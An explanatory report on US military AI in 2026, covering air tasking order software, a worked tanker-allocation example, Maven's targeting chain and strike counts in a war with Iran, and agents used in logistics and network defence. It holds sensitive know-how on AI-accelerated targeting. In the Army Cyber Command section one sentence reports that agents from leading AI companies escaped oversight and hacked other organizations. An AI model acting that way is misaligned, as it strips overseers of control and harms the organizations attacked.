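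The Air Force has long used the Theater Battle Management Core System for this work, which Lockheed Martin developed in the late 1990s. According to CSET, the system uses the master air attack plan to generate the air tasking order, the airspace control order (which sets corridors and restricted areas) and the special instructions on procedures. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2021 that engineers find the system hard to update because its parts are so tightly connected.

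The Air Force first relied on contractors for a large upgrade called 10.2, then canceled it and moved much of the work to its own programmers. An early success was Jigsaw, a much smaller tool for planning tanker flights. Staff at the 609th Air Operations Center at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar had planned these flights by moving magnets around a whiteboard. Airmen and engineers from the software company Pivotal sat with them and built the touch-screen planner, which came into use in March 2017.

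Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Jigsaw cut daily tanker planning from at least eight hours for five or six people to two or three hours for one or two people. *Changing The Story*, a military account on DVIDS, gives similar figures. At first Jigsaw mainly digitized the whiteboard. Federal News Network later reported that the Air Force was adding automatic planning, which one official thought could increase the fuel savings up to fivefold.

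The fuel savings are harder to estimate than the labor savings. An early estimate put them at $750,000 to $1 million a week. In May 2021, Kessel Run (2021), the Air Force software factory that grew out of the project, put total savings at more than $500 million. That is an average of about $2.3 million a week since the launch, more than twice the early rate. The weekly savings may have grown as planners used the tool more.

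Kessel Run also built the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS), a set of cloud-based applications that share data. The Air Force intended it to replace the legacy system. In November 2020, the center in Qatar complained that the old software "continues to give us problems" (Katz and Ising, 2021, *Kessel Run Deploys KRADOS to Air Operations Center*). It had a test version of KRADOS a month later.

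Accounts differ on when KRADOS produced its first order. Volpe's *609th AOC optimizes ATO production, first to use KRADOS operationally* reports that in May 2021 the Qatar center became the first to use it for a master air attack plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFCENT Can Now Generate Air Tasking Orders in the Cloud* noted that month that the suite had not yet produced a specific order, but the magazine later dated the first order to May. A clearer milestone is 20 November 2022, when the center replaced the legacy system and, for the first time, built and flew its orders without it, according to Kessel Run's *AFCENT’s 609th CAOC shifts to user-focused software suite*.

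### What the centers use in 2026

Breaking Defense (2021) reported that the Air Force planned to eventually replace the old system with KRADOS at all of its roughly two dozen centers. The Air Force now counts 21 centers. In July 2026 CSET wrote that the old system still generated air tasking orders and that KRADOS was in place at "selected" centers, which it did not name. The switch to KRADOS in Qatar is the best documented.

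*Air Operations Center*, the fiscal year 2024 entry from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), gives one reason for the slow change. It describes an older configuration, Increment 10.1, as the fielded "backbone." Numerous sites had the newer Block 20 software, which includes KRADOS, but the Air Force had not put it through an operational test because it did not consider the software mature enough to run a center "across the entire spectrum of conflict." Testers watched two usability assessments and a major exercise but did not have enough data to judge whether the software was effective. Cyber testers visited a center with Block 20 installed but could not test it there. Daily use in Qatar shows that KRADOS can support real orders, but not how it would perform in a much larger war or under a determined cyberattack.

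Other tools cover narrower jobs. Puckboard schedules crews, and the Intelligent Pairing Assistant matches requests for intelligence with available sensors. CSET found no tool that appeared to manage the whole cycle, and among the newer ones it listed, only KRADOS seemed to exchange live data with working centers. The 618th Air Operations Center handles airlift and other mobility missions. Air Mobility Command describes AI there that brings relevant information to people already discussing a decision, which is the "retrieve" step of the delegation scale.

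Every combatant command had Maven licenses by early 2026. CSET says tools like Maven already support damage assessment at the end of the air tasking cycle, and it expects similar software to help produce target lists faster at the beginning. But in its account, such software still has to be linked to the legacy system that writes the orders.

It is unclear how much of the air tasking order was automated in the war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the military used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). That averages about 340 a day, but CSET says the air tasking cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets per order, so the number alone isn't evidence of a new way of building orders. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what its AI tools had produced,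 and the article doesn't identify the software used to build the daily orders.

In February 2026 Kessel Run announced a "next-generation" air operations center program that would add AI, combine data from many sources and run in the cloud. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center* lists a final request for proposals planned for November 2026 and a contract planned for June 2027. SAIC's current support contract ends in August 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force launches program to modernize Air Operations Centers*, which would leave about two months for a handover. The schedule looked less certain by May, when Defense One's *Air Force wants AI in its air-ops command-and-control system* (2026) reported that the Air Force had given no procurement timeline. According to the same article, the Air Force wanted software that could handle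 secret data and keep working when a center lost its connection.

NATO acquired one piece of this software, the refueling planner Jigsaw, in late 2020 and used it during a two-week exercise, Ramstein Ambition 21. Kessel Run delivered the tool to two NATO units. Other software and people plan the rest of the air tasking order.

### What a computer can calculate and what people have to decide

Airspace deconfliction, which means keeping aircraft and weapons out of each other's way, suits software well because a program can easily compare the route, altitude and timing of every pair of missions. With 500 missions there are 124,750 pairs, far too many for people to check by hand.

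CSET makes a similar distinction within the third stage of the air tasking cycle. It calls allocation, in which planners assign aircraft to missions, "ideally suited" to software because FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve comparable scheduling problems every day. It doubts that software can reliably choose weapons and plan the tactics of each attack, tasks that still require experienced planners.

The comparison with parcel delivery is limited because a commander has to decide how much a delayed strike matters and how much danger to accept to avoid the delay. A delivery company can put a price on a late parcel and doesn't have to plan for attacks on its vans.

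| Task | What software can calculate | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker allocation | The assignment that uses the least fuel | Which missions to drop if there are too few tankers |
| Airspace deconfliction | Where and when missions would conflict | How much separation is enough |
| Scheduling | Takeoff times that allow for repairs and crew rest | How many aircraft to hold in reserve |
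| Weapon choice | The likely damage from each weapon | The acceptable risk to crews and civilians |

Programmers can account for collateral damage in two ways. If they enter expected civilian harm as a penalty to be weighed against others, the optimizer might select a plan with more harm because it shortens a tanker route. If they set a fixed limit, the optimizer must reject any plan that exceeds it. The fixed limit is safer, but someone still has to choose the number and check the damage estimates it depends on.

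### Three tankers and three refueling areas

Suppose a center has three tankers and needs one in each of three refueling areas. The table shows how much fuel, in thousands of pounds, each tanker would burn flying to each area and back.

| | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker 1 | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| Tanker 2 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Tanker 3 | 18 | 16 | 20 |

A planner in a hurry might start with the shortest trip, Tanker 1 to North. The shortest remaining trip is Tanker 3 to East, which leaves Tanker 2 with the long flight to South. The total is 10 + 16 + 30, or 56.

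There are only six possible plans, so a program can compare them all. The best sends Tanker 1 to East, Tanker 2 to North and Tanker 3 to South, for a total of 14 + 12 + 20 = 46. Tanker 1 gives up the trip with its lowest figure so that Tanker 2 can avoid its two trips with high figures. Twelve tankers and 12 areas would have about 479 million possible plans, but standard algorithms can find the best one without listing them all.

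Two hours before takeoff, Tanker 2 breaks down. Two tankers remain for three areas, and each can cover only one. The best plans are:

| Area without a tanker | Best assignment | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| South | Tanker 1 to North, Tanker 3 to East | 26 |
| East | Tanker 1 to North, Tanker 3 to South | 30 |
| North | Tanker 1 to East, Tanker 3 to South | 34 |

If the program's only goal is to save fuel, it will move both remaining tankers, so one breakdown will change the plan for every area. It will also drop South because that area takes a lot of fuel to reach. But if fighters there are protecting a supply convoy, the commander may consider South the most important of the three areas.

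The staff can build this into the program by adding a penalty for leaving an area uncovered. Suppose the penalties are 30 for South, 20 for North and 15 for East. The total is now 56 (26 + 30) for dropping South, 54 for dropping North and 45 for dropping East, so the program drops East and leaves Tanker 3 where it was.

The answer depends heavily on these numbers. If an officer thought East deserved a penalty of 25 instead of 15, dropping it would bring the total penalty to 55, and the program would drop North instead. Neither remaining tanker would have to move. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but a ten-point difference in the officer's judgment changes which crews lose their fuel.

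A real tanker plan is more complicated. One tanker may refuel several aircraft at set times, some aircraft need different refueling equipment, and a tanker may be able to cover two areas in turn. A program can account for all of this if it has the data.

### What full automation would require

The penalties in the example are a small piece of machine-readable guidance. An air component commander's directive might give priority to coastal missile batteries, but an optimizer needs numbers that specify how much priority, and what the commander would give up for it. A language model could suggest penalties based on the directive. Someone would then have to check them, ideally by looking at which missions each set would cut.

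The air tasking order and airspace control order follow rigid, machine-readable message formats, but staffs often write the special instructions for people to read. CSET suggests using language models in narrow roles, such as drafting those instructions or preparing versions that can be shared with allies.

The optimizer would also need reliable data. CSET gives the example of a target that requires four long-range missiles. A squadron has two available pilots and two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two of the missiles. That appears to be enough, but the pilots may not be qualified to use that missile, and the planning center may not know this without calling the squadron. Units currently handle the uncertainty by promising the center a set number of sorties a day, each with a general-purpose load of weapons. Planners can then work without knowing the state of every aircraft, but they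 lose some flexibility.

Bad data can do more damage when a program acts on it automatically. CSET warns that if staffs keep separate copies of target lists, one copy may still show a target that another headquarters has moved to the no-strike list. A shared, current database could prevent that. But if the shared entry were wrong, every new plan would include the mistake.

With reliable data, a center could replan whenever something important changed. Today, the target list normally locks 36 hours before flying begins, the master air attack plan is due at about 24 hours, and the order goes out at 12. This schedule frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to CSET. A couple of dozen known targets had suddenly become more important, but he had to wait three or four days to have them attacked. There were too many to treat as dynamic targets, because a center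 keeps only a few aircraft ready for those.

In continuous replanning, software would keep a rolling plan for perhaps the next three days and revise it after each new target or breakdown. Crews need time to study a mission, and ground staff need time to load weapons, so the plan would have to become harder to change as takeoff approached. One way is to freeze each mission a few hours before takeoff, with exceptions for emergencies. Another is to add a penalty for each change, so the software would move a tanker, for example, only if the benefit were large.

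A center would also need a rule for approving changes. If the software produced a new plan every hour and the commander had to approve each one, there would be 24 approvals a day instead of one. A more workable rule might look like this:

| Change | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Small change in timing | A tanker arrives 20 minutes late, and every aircraft still has enough fuel | Within limits set earlier; the software notifies the crews |
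| Different aircraft, same missions | Two tankers swap areas | The duty officer |
| A mission dropped | East loses its tanker | The air component commander or a delegate |
| A new target or greater risk to civilians | Fighters go to a different building | A person with authority over the strike, after the usual checks |

The first row describes execution under standing permission, which needs a limit on total change. Six 20-minute delays, each small enough to go through without approval, would together move a tanker by two hours. The software should therefore measure every change against the last plan a person approved, not against its own latest version.

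### How much time automation could save

Allocation takes 12 to 18 hours, and CSET estimates that software could cut this to a few hours, including human review. It expects producing the order, normally a six-hour stage, to take only as long as reviewing and approving the documents. If allocation took three hours and production took one, the center would save 14 to 20 hours. A 72-hour cycle would still last 52 to 58 hours unless the earlier work on targets and weapons also became faster. CSET expects that work to become faster too, with target development gaining the most.

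Some officers want a much shorter air tasking cycle. A paper summarized in Air University's *Epic Fury* recommends using AI-assisted planning to cut it to 12 hours for missions near coasts. Part of the speed would come from removing an approval step, because the paper also proposes giving brigades "immediate littoral engagement windows" so that they don't have to ask for clearance each time.

The strongest argument for automation may be flexibility. When one aircraft drops out, software can work through all the effects on tankers, escorts and airspace before the next takeoff, which people can rarely do. It can then show the commander several ways to repair the plan. It also removes a lot of copying between documents, which takes time and introduces errors. A center could get these benefits and still keep its daily order.

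Commanders have good reasons to keep humans in charge of the daily air tasking order for now. Officers who built a plan know why a tanker is in the south and what moving it would disrupt. CSET says the flaws of the present process are fairly well understood, unlike those of AI-supported planning. A fixed order also lets crews, allies and other services plan around it. And if an attack cuts the center off from its data, someone will have to build the next day's order without the optimizer. The Air Force requires the next system to work while disconnected, but that helps only if the staff can still judge whether a plan built on old data makes sense.

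A center could test the software without giving it any authority. For several weeks, the software would plan each day's missions alongside the staff, using the same targets and aircraft. Officers would record every change they would make to its plan and why. If most of the changes came from missing data, the Air Force would need to improve its databases before improving the optimizer. If most came from disagreements about priorities, the commander's guidance would need more work.

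## The Maven Smart System in exercises and in the 2026 war with Iran

The Maven Smart System has a longer public record than the newer planning agents. Army units have used it in exercises since 2020, and Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used it in Operation Epic Fury. Outsiders know a fair amount about how the platform works but far less about how much time it saved in the war, because nearly all the figures come from the Pentagon or from Palantir, which sells it.

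The wider Pentagon program behind the platform is also called Maven. It began in 2017 and develops image-recognition models, among other things. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner.

### From a sensor feed to a strike

CSIS pieced together how the platform works from Pentagon demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. If a drone films a missile launcher beside a road, the work runs roughly like this:

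1. Maven takes in the drone's video along with satellite images, radar data, signals intelligence and the positions of friendly units. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. An image-recognition model finds the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on the screen.
3. An analyst checks the label and confirms or rejects it.
4. The analyst's team requests a strike, and the software passes the request up the chain of command for approval.
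5. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could attack, and an officer compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. The officer picks one and orders the strike from the same screen.
7. The staff watches the result through drone or satellite feeds and stores a damage assessment in Maven.

The third step matters because, as CSET warns, image-recognition models can assign a wrong label with high confidence. The sixth step is execution after approval, which puts Maven further along the delegation scale than Thunderforge and Agent Network as officially described. In the Army's version, once a person approves, Maven sends the target data and the fire order directly to the artillery's control system.

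Staffs used to do this work across several systems. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told an audience in March 2026 that people had moved detections by hand between "eight or nine" systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives the number as "six, eight, ten" by September.

The demonstrations follow one target at a time, but a campaign needs a plan for all its targets. Defense One (2026) describes how Central Command makes one. The intelligence directorate keeps a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of protected buildings. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail. The plans directorate then turns the database into a war plan, from which the operations directorate produces air tasking orders.

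AI can also support several of these jobs. RUSI lists collateral damage estimation as one of them. Target Workbench, a Palantir program for the Air Force, has an optional AI tool that searches reports and other unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. RUSI writes that it "remains unclear" how closely people supervised such functions in Iran.

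### What the language models add

Image recognition can find a launcher but can't read an intelligence report. Language models, so far Anthropic's Claude, handle the text. The Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe four tools:

- Maven Threads analyzes documents that a user uploads.
- Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on a headquarters' own information and software.
- Maven Logic lets staff build and test functions that use a language model without writing code.
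- A disclosure tool searches the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, tracks requests and distributes the products that allies may see.

The first tool mostly retrieves and drafts. The capabilities of an assistant built in Agent Studio depend on the software its builder connects to it. The disclosure tool appears to go further, since Palantir describes it as "auto-disseminating" products. It is unclear from CSIS's account whether a person approves each release or only sets the rules in advance.

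Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. For example, 40 sightings of a launcher over two weeks might show that its crew keeps returning to the same tunnel. Batir also said the models help analysts interpret the enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. These tasks are harder than summarizing, and in MA-Bench, models met only a third of the requirements that called for a judgment no document contained.

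Most of the public evidence on proposed courses of action is promotional. In a 2023 Palantir video of planned features, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives several options and advances one through the same interface. In March 2026 the company described an agent that took detections from drone sensors and suggested next steps. Neither example shows how often an experienced officer would accept the suggestions.

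### Scarlet Dragon and the 2,000 people

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed much of the platform in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a test of whether soldiers could use AI to find targets in imagery of a wide area and pass them digitally to a unit that could fire, General John Cogbill of the corps told MeriTalk (2024). The first attempt did not go especially well, according to CSET. By August 2024 the corps could pass a target this way in under a minute, Cogbill said in remarks that C4ISRNET reported.

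Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that each exercise began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Engineers revised the software in 90-day cycles, and soldiers then tried each new version in an exercise.

The comparison with 2003 also comes from her paper. She reports that about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell, she writes, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members." Her team interviewed soldiers and contractors, watched an exercise in June 2023 and received Maven data from the corps. But she doesn't explain how anyone measured performance, and she gives no source for the 2003 number. CSIS and the later CSET paper both took the comparison from her, so their accounts don't confirm it independently. CSET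 dates the corps's result to 2022, while CSIS dates it to the 2023–2024 exercises.

The two numbers may not cover the same people, since the 20 were in the cell itself, while the 2,000 seem to include everyone whose work supported the earlier cell. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven for the exercises, and some interviewees put the number at 70. Palantir engineers worked beside the soldiers. Some firms worked at a loss, so even the contract payments would understate the effort.

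The conditions also differed, since practice targets don't hide among civilians or shoot back, and a corps in an exercise can choose what to practice. Apart from AI, computers and satellite links improved between 2003 and 2022. The corps could have isolated the effect of AI by running the same scenario twice, once with the image recognition switched off. But the gap is so large that a fairer count would probably still show a saving. Even if the true number of people was 200 rather than 20, the corps would have used a tenth of the labor.

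According to Probasco's interviews, soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and they sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. They could do this partly because they knew the software well and had its developers nearby, advantages that a staff officer new to the software would lack.

Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if every decision needed two people.

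General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when Scarlet Dragon began, later led Central Command and took parts of the system with him, so Central Command had been using some of these methods well before the war with Iran.

### The strike counts in Operation Epic Fury

US forces hit 1,000 targets on the opening day, according to Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity (2026). One of the targets was a school in Minab. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that on 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000. Those 38 days ended at about the time of the 7 April ceasefire.

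The average of about 340 a day hides an uneven pace. On 11 March, the twelfth day, Central Command's Admiral Brad Cooper gave a total of 5,500, which CSET cites. Subtracting each total from the next gives these approximate rates:

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The next 11 days | 4,500 | 410 |
| The last 26 days | 7,500 | 290 |

Al-Monitor (2026) reports that CSIS estimated the campaign settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. That is roughly consistent with the official totals, although the average for the last 26 days is just under 300.

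Outsiders can check that a very large air campaign took place, but the totals come from the government. They also depend on what counts as a target. An airfield could count as one target, or as 30 if the staff lists each hangar and fuel tank separately.

### What officials and Palantir say about speed

The claims about time are harder to check than the strike counts. Cooper said AI had helped his staff, and Stanley made two claims in his testimony to Congress in May. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, compared the war with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a column in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

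| Speaker | Work described | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Unspecified "processes" | Hours, sometimes days | Seconds |
| Stanley | "Targeting timelines" | Days | Seconds |
| Stanley | Synchronizing targeting in Central Command's region | Weeks | Hours |
| Sankar | Targeting 1,000 sites | 50–100 analysts, six months | One person, two weeks |

These claims can't all describe the same work, because synchronizing the targeting process would not take hours if the whole process took seconds. The claims about seconds may refer to single tasks, such as searching the database for every launcher near a certain road. Synchronizing probably means getting different units to agree on targets, weapons and timing, but Stanley doesn't define it or explain how his office measured the change. His starting point of "weeks" is longer than the 72-hour air tasking cycle, so it presumably includes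 earlier work on the targets.

Sankar's figures imply that the work took 1,300 to 2,600 weeks of labor in the earlier war (50 to 100 analysts working for 26 weeks) and two weeks in the later one. The comparison would be fair only if the files were equally thorough in both wars and the one person did not rely on targets that other analysts had already studied.

Press reports add some detail but rest on anonymous sources. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude "suggested hundreds of targets," with coordinates and an order of priority. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of these suggestions without knowing how many the officers rejected. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance in the war.

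The growth in users is better documented, though the official numbers are hard to reconcile. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. In May, Stanley had reported "over 50 thousand" users and a fourfold increase. That increase can't have started from Mazol's January figure, so Stanley may have used an earlier starting date or counted only some of the users. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps expanded its access on 1 October.

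This growth is evidence that headquarters want the tool. It is weaker evidence that the tool improves decisions, because an officer who opens the shared map once a month may count the same as one who builds target lists all day. Some commands may also have joined because their superiors had started using Maven for briefings.

### How many targets were ready before the war

The published totals don't separate targets that analysts had prepared before 28 February from those they found afterward. The distinction matters most for the first day, because a crew that strikes a missile factory in the opening hours needs a target, a weapon and a flight plan before the war begins. The 1,000 strikes on day one are therefore better evidence of preparation than of how fast Maven worked during the fighting.

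The staff had plenty of time to prepare. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) says the Pentagon moved forces into the region for months before the war. The United States had also struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Central Command's database probably held thousands of possible targets by the time the war began.

Israel's 2024 campaign in Lebanon followed a similar pattern. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, the Israeli military announced 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours but only 280 on a day later that week. Lebanon borders Israel, which makes airstrikes there much easier to supply. The comparison shows that a force can start with a long target list and then slow down sharply, but it doesn't show that the United States could have done without AI, because Israel also uses AI for targeting.

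The weeks after the first day are better evidence of wartime speed. Hitting about 290 targets a day in the last 26 days required a steady flow of approved targets. RUSI writes that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in modern times, and that its widespread use of AI seems to have made this possible. Some of those targets presumably came from the prewar database too. AI may also have helped build that database, and any time this saved before the war is not counted in the wartime figures.

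The Pentagon could separate these effects by publishing the share of targets that entered the database after the war began and the time from first detection to strike for those targets.

### How much of the gain came from AI

Maven combines AI with ordinary software that connects databases and shows their data on one map. That software may account for much of the time saved. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the program, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it.

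In a 100-hour job, collecting would take 97 hours and analysis three. If software without any AI cut the collecting to seven hours, the whole job would take ten hours, a tenth of the original time. A model that only made the analysis instant would save three hours.

Cukor's percentages are surely rough, and collecting and analyzing overlap. Image recognition does some of the collecting when it finds the few useful seconds in a day of drone video. It also lets a staff use imagery that would often go unexamined otherwise. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's images.

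Several sources estimate how much AI has increased the pace of targeting. CSIS says 1,000 strikes in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven. It also cites an anonymous official's claim, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from image recognition. The Rudaw column, citing the Washington Post, reports a rise from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. These figures may all come from one estimate, since 100 multiplied by ten and then by five is 5,000.

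Even if the figure of 5,000 targets a day is correct, it measures Maven's processing capacity. US forces struck about 340 a day, roughly one-fifteenth as many. Officers probably rejected some targets and considered others too unimportant to attack, which would explain part of the difference. But if Maven had that much capacity, something other than target processing limited the pace of the campaign.

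### The delays that remained

The daily schedule was probably one limit. According to the Ukrainian website Hvylya, staff typically planned the campaign's air tasking orders two days ahead. If so, a target that an analyst approved in the morning could still wait until the day after next, unless the staff treated it as urgent and had an aircraft free.

Another was supply. The Pentagon estimated a total cost of $33.4 billion by 29 June, including $22.3 billion worth of munitions, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. The munitions figure probably includes interceptors that US forces fired at Iranian missiles and drones, so it can't be divided by the number of targets to get a cost per target. At the September conference where Mazol spoke, Stanley asked whether the department's supply chains could sustain the pace of those 38 days for months or years. He said his office was "really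 good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting supply data all the way back to the factories. Mazol said a shortage of secure computing power was one of the biggest challenges, because the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centers.

Intelligence analysis is a third limit. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser to Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "really earned its place," but that vendors kept overpromising automated analysis, which "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). By analysis he meant more than searching or summarizing, which he agreed AI can speed up. An image model can detect trucks outside a building, but an analyst has to work out whether they belong to a missile unit or a food distributor, and whether the building's use has changed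 since the last report.

Damchik is more cautious than Batir, but their views may not conflict. A language model can suggest that a pattern of truck movements looks like a missile unit, and an analyst may still need hours to confirm it. Damchik's praise for target recognition also carries some weight because he advises the Army on the technology and wasn't selling it.

### Ammunition and the data that Maven lacks

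CSET's *Beyond Targeting* looks for other staff work that could benefit as much as targeting did. It covers the air tasking cycle and includes a case study on ammunition for Army artillery, which units use up sooner when targeting is faster.

The supply process has four steps, and Maven already has most of what it needs for only the first:

| Step | What Maven could use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
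| Forecast demand | Current and planned targets | Little |
| Find out what each unit has | Units' supply reports | Complete, accurate and current reports |
| Draft the order | The forecast and the stock figures | The status of depots and transport units |
| Plan the delivery | Routing methods like those of parcel companies | A live map of usable roads and threats |

With that data, software could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send, and could produce a delivery plan in minutes. No such tool exists yet, but CSET expects a saving comparable to the one it reports for targeting. It also cautions that speeding up a process rarely helps much unless a headquarters changes who decides and who checks.

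The researchers think building the software is easier than supplying it with data. Units keep much of the information in their own spreadsheets and slides, and the people who maintain them worry that others will misread the figures or find mistakes. At nearly every command the researchers contacted, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system behind targeting. About 20 years ago, a Pentagon review called for common data standards. Since then the armed forces have become much better at sharing intelligence and the locations of their own units, but have made little progress in sharing current data on ammunition stocks, trucks and drivers.

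## Staff tasks that agents already carry out

In the Army's version of Maven, software sends a fire order only after a person approves it. Elsewhere in the US military, agents already do smaller jobs without anyone approving each step. Most of their documented work produces text for a person to read, but Army Cyber Command lets agents work on a live network.

### Transportation Command's bots

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, built many of its AI tools during Operation Epic Fury. When the war began, the command's leaders moved data scientists and engineers into the operations center from another building, where they had received requests by email. Ryan Samuelson, the chief data and AI officer, gave these specialists 24 hours to deliver a first version of each tool. They built about 33 apps in two weeks, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped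 dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026).

One of these tools was a bot that read State Department cables as they arrived and reported on those likely to affect the command, such as cables about a country's overflight restrictions. The team later gave it Maven's data on aircraft and cargo. Each morning the commander, General Randall Reed, could ask it what had happened in the past 24 hours and, in about 15 seconds, get a summary that included how many movements were late. Four or five people used to spend hours preparing such a summary.

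The bot starts work without a request, so it seems more independent than it is. It produces a report, which places it at the "retrieve" and "draft" steps of the delegation scale. During the war the command also rerouted aircraft and spread out its fuel storage. In DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026), Reed says software helps develop "options and decisions," but he describes the rerouting as the command's own work.

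A bad summary is easy to correct if somebody notices the error in time. If the bot leaves out a cable saying that a country will close its airspace at midnight, a planner who learns of the closure at 22:00, before a cargo plane takes off, can easily change its route. After takeoff, the crew may have to divert. To judge the bot, the command would need to know how often it omits a cable that an officer would have flagged.

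Other supply tools also seem to inform planners. Navigator, a Gallatin AI program that runs inside Maven, shows Army planners their inventory, personnel and equipment in one place, according to Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software*. Daws (2026), in *U.S. TRANSCOM deploys randomised AI to secure military logistics*, describes a tool that helps Transportation Command's planners protect supply networks from disruption by making the networks less predictable.

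Two-way database connections could let such tools change a shipment's record as well as read it. Stanley told Congress that his office had set up two-way data sharing for GATES and TRAC2ES, which track air cargo and patient evacuations. He didn't say that agents change records in either system. If an agent entered the wrong destination for a shipment, ground crews might load the pallets onto the wrong plane before anyone checked the record.

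### Army Cyber Command's agents

In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, initially about a dozen people under a colonel, to build agents for network operations. It started with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer. By October it had planned a whole Cyber Protection Team made of agents. Human teams of this kind look for intruders on military networks and help remove them.

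In *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), explains how the command introduces agents. They first train in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a working environment, and then move to the Army's part of the Defense Department network. People check an agent's work and retrain it before the next task. Eubank compares the agents to new human operators, who are "only allowed to do so much." The command gives the agents more freedom as they improve.

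If people check the work after each task, the agent presumably takes the steps within a task without separate approval. That would be execution under standing permission, but this is uncertain because Eubank doesn't list what an agent may change. An agent that only reads network traffic and reports suspicious activity is still drafting, while one that disconnects a computer is acting. Someone can reconnect the computer, but the unit can't use it in the meantime. Deleted files are harder to restore, and losing them is worse if they were the only evidence of how an intruder got in.

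Eubank said none of the agents had "strayed." This matters because agents from leading AI companies had recently escaped oversight and hacked other organizations. But Eubank gave no error rates, and an agent that stays within its permissions can still block legitimate traffic or miss an intruder.

He also said that the guardrails come from what people have learned by operating, defending and attacking networks. Those lessons may not cover an agent's speed. A supervisor who checks after four hours would have 20 changes to review if a person made five an hour, but 2,000 if an agent made 500 an hour. The command could limit the number of changes between checks, however long the task takes.

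The Army has a strong reason to accept some of this risk, because attackers use AI too and a defender who waits for approval may respond too late. Under a second effort, Project Griffin, the Army wants companies to build a larger set of defensive agents. It received more than 100 submissions and had narrowed them to two by October.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, as Kelly (2026) announced in *Gemini for Government*. The tool lets any of the department's three million personnel build an agent by describing a job in ordinary language. ChatGPT joined the portal in August with similar custom assistants for repeatable work such as filling in travel forms, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

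Counts of these agents differ. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) quotes an official who put the number at 103,000 by mid-April. On 1 May the department announced "hundreds of thousands," according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), but two weeks later Stanley told Congress there were "over 60,000." He may have used an old figure or counted only some of the agents. The highest count, more than half a million, comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated page sponsored by Google.

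The number of agents is a poor guide to how much work they do. By mid-April people had used them 1.1 million times, or about 11 times per agent. The official put current use at 180,000 sessions a week, fewer than two per agent. A few popular agents probably account for most of the use, and many others were probably tried only once.

The GenAI.mil portal itself is busier. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, reports that 1.7 million people had used it by September, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher number from the same month, so the two officials who supplied these figures must have counted users differently.

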